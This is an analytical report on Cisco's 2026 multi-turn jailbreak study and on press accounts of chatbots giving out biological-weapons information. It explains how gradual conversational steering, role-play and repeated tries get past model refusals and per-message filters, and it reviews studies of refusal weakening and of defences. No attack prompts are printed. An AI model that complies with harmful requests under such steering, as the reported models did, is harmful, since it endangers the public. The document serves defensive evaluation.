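Most of the large differences remain clear even with the wider margins. GPT-5.4's rate is 13.5 points above Claude Opus 4.5's, and the margin on that difference is at most about 11 points. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in the study, but it is not clearly better than Claude Opus 4.5 even with the narrow margins. Claude Opus 4.6 did 5 points worse than the older Opus 4.5. That would be a real decline if the attacks were independent, but otherwise it could easily be chance.

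Cisco could settle some of these cases with data it already has. When two models were given the same test, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which cancels out much of the noise because it comes from some questions being harder than others. A study of fifteen models has 105 pairs, and even if all the models were equally safe, about five pairs would look different at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to many models at once, and the *evalci* library tightens the threshold to allow for the number of pairs.

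Most individual topics have only five attacks per model, so a model's rate on one of them must be a multiple of 20%. A model that fell to 45% of attacks on a topic would still withstand all five about one time in twenty. The formula for *h* fails here because it gives a margin of zero for a model that withstood all five. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against margins of this kind for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points. Conley and Chang tell readers not to treat these figures as stable and to use them only to choose what to test next.

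Across all fifteen models combined, the rates by topic ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats (54 attacks) to 61.33% for murder (75 attacks). These samples are small, but the gap is wide enough to make a model's overall rate a poor guide to its rate on any particular topic.

### Hard prompts, unchecked labels and missing filters

Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for breadth and partly for their high success rate. They deliberately made the prompts on sensitive subjects, such as violence and self-harm, difficult. This is reasonable in a stress test, since easy prompts would show little difference between good models. But as the researchers state plainly, the percentages describe results on Cisco's collection of attacks, not how often an ordinary user, or even an ordinary attacker, would succeed. They don't say which models the prompts had succeeded against before. If a tested model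 had been used to select the prompts, it would look worse than the rest.

Some of Cisco's prompts may not have asked for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found many that a model could answer without breaking any company's rules. Only one of ten prompts in a category on political activities was a clear violation. Outsiders cannot repeat this check on Cisco's prompts, which are private, but it is hard to define what counts as harmful in categories like profanity and specialised advice.

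The success and failure labels are a weaker point. Conley and Chang took them from Cisco's data without rechecking them. They treated how much of the labelling people did, and how well those people agreed, as outside the study. They describe an attack success rate as a rate under Cisco's own labelling rules, not as a measure of actual harm.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what imperfect labels do to a success rate:

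$$\text{measured rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In this formula, *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts correctly, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that Cisco's judge correctly counted 90% of successful attacks and miscounted 5% of failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% would then correspond to a true rate of about 7%, Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% to about 3%, and the 88.30% for Grok without reasoning to 98%. Errors of this size would hardly affect the conclusion about Grok. But Cisco also stressed that even the best model had a meaningful failure rate, and failed attacks miscounted as successes could account for much of that rate.

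The errors may also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two imaginary systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time about both. If the judge is too lenient with one and too harsh with the other, the measured rates could be 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook one safe behaviour of the older Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. To rule out such differences, Cisco would have to report its judge's accuracy for each model.

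The last limit is that Conley and Chang tested the models through the interfaces that developers use, without the content filters and extra instructions of a finished product. They warn that their results do not describe such products. Filters should lower the attacks' success rates. Chang accepted this in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, but argued that guardrails only reduce the risk and that every product still depends on the underlying model.

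Sambamoorthy and colleagues note that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off, so a leaderboard score may reflect both the model and its provider's protection. They don't name the providers or models. The rates don't describe finished products, and some may not describe the model alone.

### The three recommendations

Conley and Chang propose three routines, which they call "rituals", for organisations that release or buy models. All three would work without Cisco's products. They point out that the American government's risk framework for AI and the European Union's AI Act both call for tests against hostile users, but don't specify how many turns a test should last. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) suggested that single-turn scores would fail a strict reading of such rules, but that is hard to infer when the rules don't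 mention turns.

The first is to publish success rates for each of the five strategies whenever a developer releases a model. Conley and Chang conclude that an overall rate can hide a weakness to one strategy, because the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart within each strategy. That gap doesn't support their conclusion, since the overall rates are also 80 points apart and the spread within each strategy mostly reflects Grok without reasoning doing badly at everything. To show a hidden weakness, they would need a single model whose rates differ sharply between strategies. They report "material variation" of this kind even among the safer models, but with about 93 attacks per strategy, each of those rates has a margin of error of at least 5 points, and nearer 10 for several models.

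Publishing the breakdown would take little effort and could still be useful. Developers would have to agree on an attacker, a judge and a definition of an attack, because otherwise the company with the weakest attacker would report the best results. Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations focus on these definitions.

Conley and Chang would also hold back a release if the new model did more than 3 points worse than the old one on any of the three most successful types of prompt or the three most vulnerable kinds of content. They chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest single-turn margin in the study, 2.11 points for Nova Lite. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and each type of prompt or content includes only some of them. If a group had 100 prompts, a success rate of 25% and independent results, an unchanged model would appear to worsen by more than 3 points about three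 times in ten.

The rule's choice of content is a bigger drawback. The three kinds that would block a release are hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, because attacks on those succeeded most often. A developer following the rule would delay a model that swore slightly more but release one that had become more helpful to someone making a weapon. Because these harms differ so much, a better rule would consider how severe a failure is as well as how common.

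Finally, Cisco wants a person to review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn failure rates are more than 15 points apart. That would flag eight of the fifteen, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose single-turn scores made them look safer than they were. But the gap doesn't measure how often a model fails. The rule flags Nova 2 Lite, the model most resistant to multi-turn attacks, and would pass a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests.

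A separate limit on each rate would be simpler and would catch both kinds of failure. Cisco's leaderboard neither sets a limit nor flags the gap between the rates, and its plain average can hide the problem that Conley and Chang describe. With the rates in their study, GPT-5.4 scores 86.3 out of 100. Sambamoorthy and colleagues label scores of 85 or higher "Excellent", although about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded.

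## July 2026: what was reported about biological weapons

According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, by gradually steering the conversations around the models' restrictions. The Next Web and the other outlets that relayed the story add very little about the tests. Conley and Chang's May study does not discuss a separate result for biological weapons.

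### From the Journal to other outlets

The Journal published its investigation on Saturday 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). This is consistent with the 26 July date on *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), a computer-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

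Neither the OECD entry nor Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, published by Gizmodo on 27 July, mentions Cisco. Both are about members of the public who asked ChatGPT for such information, and those users seem to have been the Journal's main subject. Pearl lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. Cisco's security team fits none of these descriptions, so its tests were probably a smaller, separate part of the story.

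The Next Web and Digital Trends reported the tests on 27 July, the latter in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (Vivek, 2026). A Chinese financial news site published *三款主流AI，五轮诱导，可泄露生物武器危险信息* (金融界, 2026) on 28 July. On 29 July, CybersecAsia mentioned the tests in one sentence, crediting "researchers" without naming Cisco.

These accounts differ in some details. The Next Web reports that the researchers succeeded within five turns, while CybersecAsia says it took about five. Vivek's headline refers to bioweapon "recipes", but The Next Web reports only "information", which could mean something much less dangerous.

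Only 金融界 says outright that the researchers never asked for the forbidden content directly, though The Next Web's description of gradual steering suggests the same. 金融界 is the weakest of these sources, because its article carries a notice that AI generated the text from third-party data and credits CNMO, a Chinese technology site that cited unnamed foreign media. The detail may be accurate, or the AI may have produced it by misinterpreting "steering".

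Cisco does not appear to have published anything on the biological tests. Its May report and the blog post that Chang co-wrote about it give no biological results. The only public information appears to be one remark from a named Cisco researcher and a newspaper's description of what her team did.

### Chang's statement

Amy Chang said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user, according to The Next Web, which paraphrases her, and 金融界, which quotes her in Chinese. The two versions agree in substance, but neither preserves her English wording. She and Conley had made a similar point on Cisco's blog in May, writing that no closed model in their study could be called safe under repeated attack.

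Taken literally, the statement is hard to dispute, because any safeguard that sometimes fails will eventually fail against someone who can keep trying indefinitely. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

Chang's statement leaves open how persistent an attacker must be, which is what matters in practice. A safeguard that fails once in five attempts offers little protection, while one that fails once in 50,000 would stop nearly everyone, though neither is complete. FAR.AI's comparison of attack costs found differences of this kind between companies.

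Developers can also make repeated attempts harder. Pearl reports that OpenAI told the Journal it can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information. A user who loses an account after a few suspicious conversations would have to open new accounts to make 300 attempts.

### The 88% in the headline

The Next Web wrote in its headline that no AI model fully resists bioweapon queries, and added "Attack success rates hit 88%." Most readers would wrongly conclude that up to 88% of Cisco's attempts to get bioweapons content succeeded. They could make the same mistake when reading the article itself, because it gives the range of 8% to 88% across 15 models straight after Chang's remark.

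That range almost certainly comes from the May study, which tested the same number of models from the same five companies and found the same two extremes. Help Net Security had already printed both figures, rounded, when it covered that study.

The Next Web credits the Journal with the five-turn finding but gives no source for the range. The Journal may have included the range alongside the biological tests, or The Next Web may have added it as background.

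The highest figure, 88%, is for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, and the lowest, 8%, is for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so neither describes ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The accounts of the July tests don't mention any attempt to get biological information from Grok or Nova.

The 88% also cannot be a biological result from the May data. Most topics had five attacks per model, so one model could reach 80% or 100% on such a topic but not 88%. No topic with at least 50 attacks reached 88% across all fifteen models.

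The May study makes the July finding easier to believe, because Chang's team had already bypassed the safeguards of models from all three companies on other subjects. At the May rates, an attacker would need only modest effort to succeed against all three chatbots, with one success taking on average about nine attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, four against GPT-5.4, and one or two against Gemini 3 Pro.

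Those rates may not apply to biology. They are averages over many topics, and developers protect biology more heavily than most. A conversation about weapons could be much harder to steer than one about profanity. Readers therefore can't tell from the May figures how often attacks on biological safeguards succeed, or which of the three chatbots is safest against them. They also can't conclude that Grok or Amazon's models would give out biological information, although the headline's "no AI model" implies that they would.

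### What the accounts leave out

The published accounts omit several details, each of which could make the finding much more or much less serious: which versions of the chatbots Cisco tested, how many attempts it made, how many failed, who judged the answers, how accurate and complete the answers were, and whether the products' filters were on. The Journal's own story may include some of these details.

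ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each offer several models, which their developers regularly replace. The newest OpenAI models in Cisco's May study were from the GPT-5.4 family, but by late July OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6. OpenAI may already have reduced the reported weakness if the biological tests used older models, but if they used the latest ones, the weakness survived the company's newest safeguards.

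According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers responded to earlier reports of chatbots giving dangerous biological answers by saying that many of the tests had used older models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious prompts. Nobody can check such a reply without the version numbers. The settings matter too, since turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn rate in May.

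The press accounts are consistent with either a high or a low success rate, depending on how many attempts the researchers made. One success proves that the safeguards can fail, but not that they fail often. Suppose, for simplicity, that attacks succeeded at the same rate against all three chatbots. If the researchers got through to each one on the first attempt, that rate was probably high, because a rate below 37% would produce three straight successes less than one time in twenty. But if they made 100 independent attempts on each chatbot, a rate of only 3% would give them at least one success against each 86% of the time.

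"Within five turns" describes the length of the conversations that worked, so it does not show how often attempts succeeded. An attacker can abandon a conversation that is going badly and start another, so twenty failed conversations and one success on the fourth turn would still count as success within five turns. The Next Web concluded that the gap between a model's intended and actual behaviour is "measured in sentences, not engineering cycles", which would be a fair description only if most attempts had worked.

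It is also unclear whether five turns was the most the researchers needed or a limit they set in advance. Such limits are common in research on multi-turn attacks. Singhania and colleagues stopped at five turns in their Amazon tests, and Conley and Chang cite an automated attacker called GALA that succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns against a sample of models. If Cisco set the limit in advance, some of its failed conversations might have succeeded with more turns.

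The finding also depends on who decided which answers counted as successes. A program may detect that a chatbot has stopped refusing, but only a specialist can tell whether a biological answer is correct. If Cisco relied on a program or its own security researchers, the finding shows only that the chatbots discussed a subject they should have avoided.

"Information about biological weapons" could mean the history of a treaty, textbook science, or specific help that a weapon-maker could use. The threshold for what counts matters, because OpenAI dismissed most of the jailbreaks that biologists had reported in GPT-5 as too vague to be useful in practice.

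An answer can also be long and specific but wrong. GNET mentions a chatbot's reply of several thousand words that resembled a laboratory protocol, but experts found technical inaccuracies in it. A missing or wrong step might make an answer useless to a novice, while an expert might be able to correct it. Without a specialist's assessment, the public cannot tell whether Cisco's researchers obtained a technically sound answer.

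In the Journal's story, as Pearl quotes it, biology and terrorism experts judged some of ChatGPT's exchanges with ordinary users "deadly accurate". None of the accounts that describe Cisco's tests reports that these experts also read Cisco's conversations, so their verdict can't be assumed to apply to those conversations.

The greatest uncertainty is whether Cisco's tests included the classifiers that filter the chatbots' answers. If Cisco tested the finished products, its researchers got past both refusals and classifiers in all three, which would be a serious result. If they used developer interfaces, as Conley and Chang had in May, they may mainly have measured refusal training, and a classifier might have stopped the same answers before an ordinary user saw them.

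Cisco would have to report which protections were active for each chatbot, because the product names and even knowing whether it used the developer interfaces would not establish this. Journalists often write "ChatGPT" when they mean the model behind it, and some filters also operate in the developer interfaces.

### Withholding the conversations

Cisco has good reason not to publish the conversations themselves. A transcript of a successful multi-turn attack contains both the dangerous answers and a method for getting them, so removing the chatbot's replies would leave the method intact. Other people could try the same messages on other chatbots, or adapt them after a developer had fixed the original weakness. Cisco could not retract the transcripts once copies had spread.

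Researchers outside the security business have also withheld material. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some alarming chatbot conversations with the New York Times but considered others too dangerous to share. Selective publication lets readers see part of the evidence, but they have to trust the researcher about the rest.

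Without the conversations, outsiders cannot check whether Cisco's researchers misread a harmless reply, or whether a search engine would have provided the same information. This is a greater concern because Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. A developer that disagreed with the finding would also struggle to contest it publicly without knowing what its chatbot had written. None of the accounts indicates whether Cisco privately gave the conversations to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would at least have let them look for a fix.

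The argument for secrecy applies to the conversations, but hardly to the other missing facts. An attacker could not learn what to type from a model's version number, the number of failed attempts or the judges' qualifications. Separate success rates for the three chatbots might help a would-be weapon-maker choose which one to try first, which is a reasonable objection to publishing them, but Cisco could give a single rate for all three. It already publishes a general ranking of models on its leaderboard, so it does not treat every comparison as too dangerous to release.

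Another security company, Mindgard, was more open about a similar finding from its tests of AI systems. The BBC reported the finding in September in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026). Mindgard named two models that had failed, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, both from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and said it had discovered the weakness in July. Moonshot began an internal review and told the BBC that it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

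That information lets readers identify the models and know that their developer has heard about the problem, without showing them how to repeat the attack. It does not establish how good the answers were. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the model would discuss any topic once the jailbreak worked, but that does not mean its answers were accurate.

Cisco could address the question of accuracy by showing its transcripts in confidence to biosecurity specialists who have no stake in its products. The specialists could then publish their judgment of how accurate and complete the answers were, and how much they added to what a search would find, without quoting the answers. There is a precedent in SecureBio, an outside group that has published results from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards.

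## What the results show about judging one message at a time

Cisco has not published the conversations from its July study, so outsiders can't see which safeguards failed or how. A common explanation for such failures is that safeguards judge each message separately and miss where the conversation is heading. The reasoning is sound, but Cisco's figures support it less directly than they seem to.

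### The bookshop chatbot

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot whose one rule is never to reveal how a certain novel ends. The novel follows four sisters, one of whom dies in the last chapter, and the other three return in a sequel. A customer asks whether the eldest sister appears in the sequel, and the chatbot replies that she does. The customer then asks about the second and third sisters and gets the same reply, so the customer now knows that the youngest sister dies.

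A filter that checked each message and reply separately against the rule would block nothing. No question mentions the ending, and any shopper choosing a next book might ask one of them. Yet together the chatbot's replies give the ending away, by cutting the number of sisters who might die from four to three, then two, then one. The third reply did the most damage because it identified the sister, although its wording was no more revealing than that of the first.

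A cleverer filter that still judged one message at a time would not help. Another customer, who has asked nothing else, may send the third question in exactly the same words. The filter would have to treat both customers alike, so it would either let one learn the ending or refuse a fair question from the other. Banning all questions about the sequel would be over-refusal. To serve both customers, the filter has to take into account what each of them asked before.

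This argument against per-message safeguards does not depend on measurements. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) apply it to misuse in general in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They found that requests that look harmless separately can add up to real help with a dangerous task, and they consider such misuse impossible to detect from individual prompts. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes a similar point about self-harm and violence, where a request that seems ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

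Cisco's May study of closed models does not test the argument, however, because Conley and Chang ran the models without the content filters of a finished product. The attacks in May mainly got past the models' own refusals, and a model receives the whole conversation every time it replies. The high success rates therefore show that models often comply even when given the earlier turns, not that a filter failed because it lacked them.

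### Why a conversation can succeed where one prompt fails

In the bookshop example, the harm comes only from the replies combined. No single reply contains the ending, so judging each reply on its own can't catch it.

Earlier turns can also affect how a filter or chatbot interprets a later one. If the customer writes "and the youngest?", a filter that reads only those three words can't judge them, because their meaning depends on the previous question. The chatbot can read the earlier questions, but after a long, friendly discussion of the plot it may treat a question about the ending as just another question about the plot. In that case a single reply contains the forbidden content, and the chatbot misjudges it because of the earlier discussion.

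A conversation also gives a safeguard more chances to fail. If the chatbot's refusals are not perfectly reliable, a customer who bluntly asks for the ending twenty times may get it once through repetition alone, without building up to it gradually or using the context to mislead the chatbot.

A safeguard needs to read the whole conversation if the harm accumulates across messages or if context disguises it. If the problem is only the number of chances an attacker gets, a more accurate safeguard that still judges each message alone would be enough.

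Cisco's success rates do not separate the effects of splitting up information, escalating step by step, and having extra chances. The first two are among its five attack strategies, but all five give the attacker extra chances. In May, role-play succeeded most often across the fifteen models, at 29.89%, and step-by-step escalation least often, at 20.04%. Press accounts of the July tests describe gradual steering, which sounds most like step-by-step escalation. However, the ten-point difference between strategies is small compared with the differences between models.

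The scoring may also have missed harmful information spread across several responses. If Cisco's judge scored each response separately, it would have marked an attack as a failure when the attacker got the answer in harmless-looking pieces.

### What extra chances alone would produce

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

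$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies the formula to Cisco's single-turn rates, with five tries per attack. The last column solves it for *n*, the number of independent tries that would produce the rate Cisco observed.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Predicted for five tries | Observed in conversation | Tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 10.5% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 13.0% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
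| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 63.2% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 87.6% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 74.6% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 99.4% | 28.87% | 0.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 87.5% | 7.89% | 0.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning need only about five tries, but GPT-5.4 needs about ten. If the attacks on GPT-5.4 lasted around five turns, something other than repetition probably helped the attacker.

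This is only an illustration, because the two tests used different content and it is unclear from the study how long an "attack" was or what counted as one. The prediction also depends on the choice of five tries. For Claude Opus 4.5, it would be 6.4% with three tries and 19.9% with ten.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, drop that assumption. They let the chance vary from request to request according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After many tries, the success rate is then approximately

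$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of tries, *α* and *β* set the shape of the curve, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of requests that still resist falls as a power of *N*, which is much slower than the exponential fall in the simple formula. A small *α* means that many requests almost never work, and extra tries then gain little.

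Feng and colleagues ran one simulation with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, which makes the average chance of success 9.1%. The simple formula predicts that five tries would succeed 37.9% of the time, while the exact version of their formula gives 28.9%. For a given average, repeated tries always succeed less often when the chance varies between requests, so the simple formula gives the most that repetition alone could achieve. For Claude Opus 4.5, that maximum is 10.5% with five tries. The minimum is 2.19%, if a few requests always worked and the rest never did. Cisco measured 11.16%, which is above that range by less than the margin of error. Five tries could therefore come close to Cisco's rate only if the risk was spread almost evenly over the requests, which seems unlikely. Either the attacks allowed more than five tries, or the conversations made them more effective, or their goals were easier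 to reach than those of the single prompts.

Results for repeated prompt injection, a different kind of attack in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, provide a check on the formula for the same model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate was 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. From the 4.7%, the formula predicts 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for 100. It gives a reasonable estimate for a handful of attempts but greatly overestimates the success of a very persistent attacker.

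Failure rates can rise with conversation length about as the formula predicts. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of language models, reports overall failure rates of 5.7%, 6.7% and 7.9% for conversations of up to five, six and seven turns. A constant risk at each turn, set to match the 5.7%, would give 6.8% and 7.9% for the longer two. Not every family of models followed this pattern. Failures in Microsoft's Phi-3 family rose from 6.6% at five turns to 11.5% at seven, above the 9.1% that constant risk would give, because these models refused early in a conversation but not later. *SAGE* offers both explanations: the model's memory of earlier turns makes it vulnerable to subtler attacks, and a longer conversation has "simply more opportunities to exploit".

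Allowing more attempts can change a ranking. On GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Two models could also switch ranks with more attempts if one had a few very weak spots and the other had many slight ones. Cisco's finding that models rank differently in conversations therefore does not by itself show that conversation itself weakens them.

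### The models that resisted conversation better

Extra tries can't lower an attacker's success rate, so Amazon's results don't fit the calculation, which would require an attack to consist of 0.2 or 0.3 tries. The simplest explanation is still that the two tests had different content, which weakens the comparison for the other models too. If a change of content could lower Nova 2 Lite's rate by 26 points, it could also have raised GPT-5.4's by 22.

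The conversation may also have made Amazon's models more cautious. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how an earlier turn changes the answer to an identical request. Each of the 60 requests asked for an unflattering opinion about a type of institution, which is not dangerous but which models often decline to give. Jordan sent each request ten times to each of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, either alone or after one of several opening turns.

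All nine models gave the opinion less often when the opening turn was a neutral factual question on the same topic, with compliance falling by 17.8 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. When the model had just refused a more extreme version of the request, the effect varied by model. Compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.

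The increase did not extend to requests for usable content. Jordan repeated the test with requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks. Most of these requests were for things like instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to comply, and Claude Opus 5 became less willing by 13.3 points. These results show that a conversation can make a model either more or less willing to comply. They make a similar effect in Amazon's models plausible, though Jordan did not test any of them.

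Researchers disagree about how long such hardening lasts. In Amazon's own 2025 tests, attackers rarely succeeded after the model refused at the first turn. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark in which users later clarify what they want, found that conversations reached similar levels of harm whether or not they began with a firm refusal. However, the study's statistical model linked a safer first reply to a safer conversation. Conley and Chang do not report how often Amazon's models refused at the first turn, so readers cannot tell whether early refusals protected them.

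### Why refusals weaken

The best evidence that earlier turns mislead a model comes from experiments that hold everything else constant. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft ran such experiments for *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They used two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, the ordinary model and one with circuit breakers, which are extra training that disrupts the reply by changing the model's internal activity when it processes harmful content.

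Circuit breakers had held a range of single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, but 54.2% of Microsoft's automated multi-turn attacks succeeded. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because each multi-turn attack could run for ten turns and also go back and try again ten times. If an attacker made twenty independent tries, each with a 3.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 54% of the time.

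A second experiment ruled out extra chances as the explanation for the success of multi-turn attacks. The team trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful replies from the model's internal activity. The probe was more than 99% accurate on single-turn examples. The team then repeatedly showed the model the same final reply from a successful attack, each time with more of the preceding conversation. The probe labelled less of the reply harmful as more turns were included. Adding the first earlier turn usually caused most of the drop.

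Joining all the turns into a single message hardly changed the result, so the content of the earlier text mattered more than the number of turns. The experiment covered only one family of models and five attacks, all chosen because they had worked. It supports the idea that context can disguise a harmful reply, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

A later study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), seems to contradict it. Husieva and Alvarez used three automated attack methods on three models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The two kinds became easier to tell apart as the attack went on. They concluded that the attacks do not work by suppressing the model's internal signal that something is harmful.

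The two findings can both be true. Microsoft's probe was trained on single prompts and read the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest signal from directions computed from whole conversations and read at the end of the user's message. A model may represent the danger in a form that a detector trained on single prompts misses. Husieva and Alvarez also found that this harm signal was only weakly related to the activity that distinguished failed attacks from successful ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. A model may therefore represent a conversation as harmful without this causing it to refuse.

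Husieva and Alvarez's results also bear on the bookshop argument. Harmful and harmless conversations were generally harder to separate when the model received only the latest message, so a per-message safeguard would have lost some of the signal that distinguishes them. However, Husieva and Alvarez did not alter the signals to see whether the models' behaviour changed, so their results show only a correlation. The later messages may also simply have been more explicit.

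One harmless exchange does not seem to be enough to weaken refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an internal signal related to refusal that appeared for 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone and 89.5% of the same prompts sent after a harmless question and answer. The signal may have persisted because the harmful requests were equally explicit in both cases. A multi-turn attack changes the later requests as well as the conversation before them.

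Very long conversations may involve a different problem. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The company was describing many messages over a long period, not five turns.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found one way this might happen. Training gives a chatbot a default character, the helpful assistant. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of three open-weight models that corresponds to this character. In some conversations the models drifted away from it and gave harmful or bizarre replies. Such replies became less common when the researchers kept activity along that direction within its normal range. They concluded that training ties a model only loosely to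 its assistant character.

Drift of this kind probably explains little of what Cisco reported in July. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature caused it, but the models stayed in character during coding, practical instructions and other well-defined tasks, which most biology questions would resemble. Drift is more likely to explain the success of attacks that ask the model to play a role, and Lu and colleagues found that their method also helped against those.

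### A fault in training or in what the safeguard sees

A model that already receives the whole conversation may need training to use it, since giving it more to read will not fix its refusals. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRACE* on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They trained it to review the conversation before each reply, weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and then decide whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% under the strongest other defence they tested.

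The retrained model still answered 93.3% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, so it had not become safe by refusing everything. It was given the same conversations as the original model, so the original's failures cannot have come from missing information. The result is limited as evidence about training because five of the seven kinds of attack had also supplied training examples, and because the retrained model differed from the original in reasoning before it answered as well as in its training examples.

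OpenAI found something similar in ChatGPT. After it trained the model to use context, safe replies in long conversations improved by 50% in tests on suicide and self-harm and by 16% in tests on harm to others. The company does not give the starting rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The work did not cover biology, but OpenAI says it may extend the approach to that area.

Grok's results with and without reasoning also support this conclusion. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, even though the model saw no more of the conversation. Part of the drop came from better refusals in general, since the single-turn rate fell too. But by the simple formula, the lower single-turn rate should have cut multi-turn success only from 87.6% to 74.6%, and Cisco measured 43.47%. Reasoning may have helped Grok connect the latest message with the earlier ones.

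Reasoning alone may not be enough to defend against multi-turn attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests another defence against them, reports that letting a model deliberate without committing to a decision recovered little of the protection. Miah and colleagues' model had to both reason and commit to a decision before it answered, and it is unknown how much each contributed to its improvement.

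A model's vulnerability to multi-turn attacks depends heavily on its training and settings, which developers can change. Attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, one setting halved the rate for Grok, and three models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Cisco's blog called this vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier", which is too strong a claim about the models themselves.

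The description fits filters better. A filter that reads only the latest message couldn't tell the two bookshop customers apart, however it was trained. Even reading a whole conversation may not be enough when someone spreads a task over several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, in simulated cyberattacks, a monitor that kept track across many conversations caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns, while a standard monitor with a similar rate of false alarms caught 75%.

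Even if the products' filters were on and failed in the July study, they may have checked too little of the conversation or misclassified what they checked.

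## How dangerous the answers were

A safeguard fails whenever a chatbot writes something it should have withheld, but the danger depends on what the answer lets a person do that they couldn't do without it. Cisco has not published any of the answers from its July tests, so the evidence has to come from conversations that other people shared and from trials of whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology.

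### The scientists' transcripts

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that scientists had given it more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed biological attacks in detail. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a reprint of the article, the chatbots explained how to obtain materials, make weapons and release them in public places. Kevin Esvelt supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for a company he could not name, and said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company later added safeguards, but he considered them insufficient.

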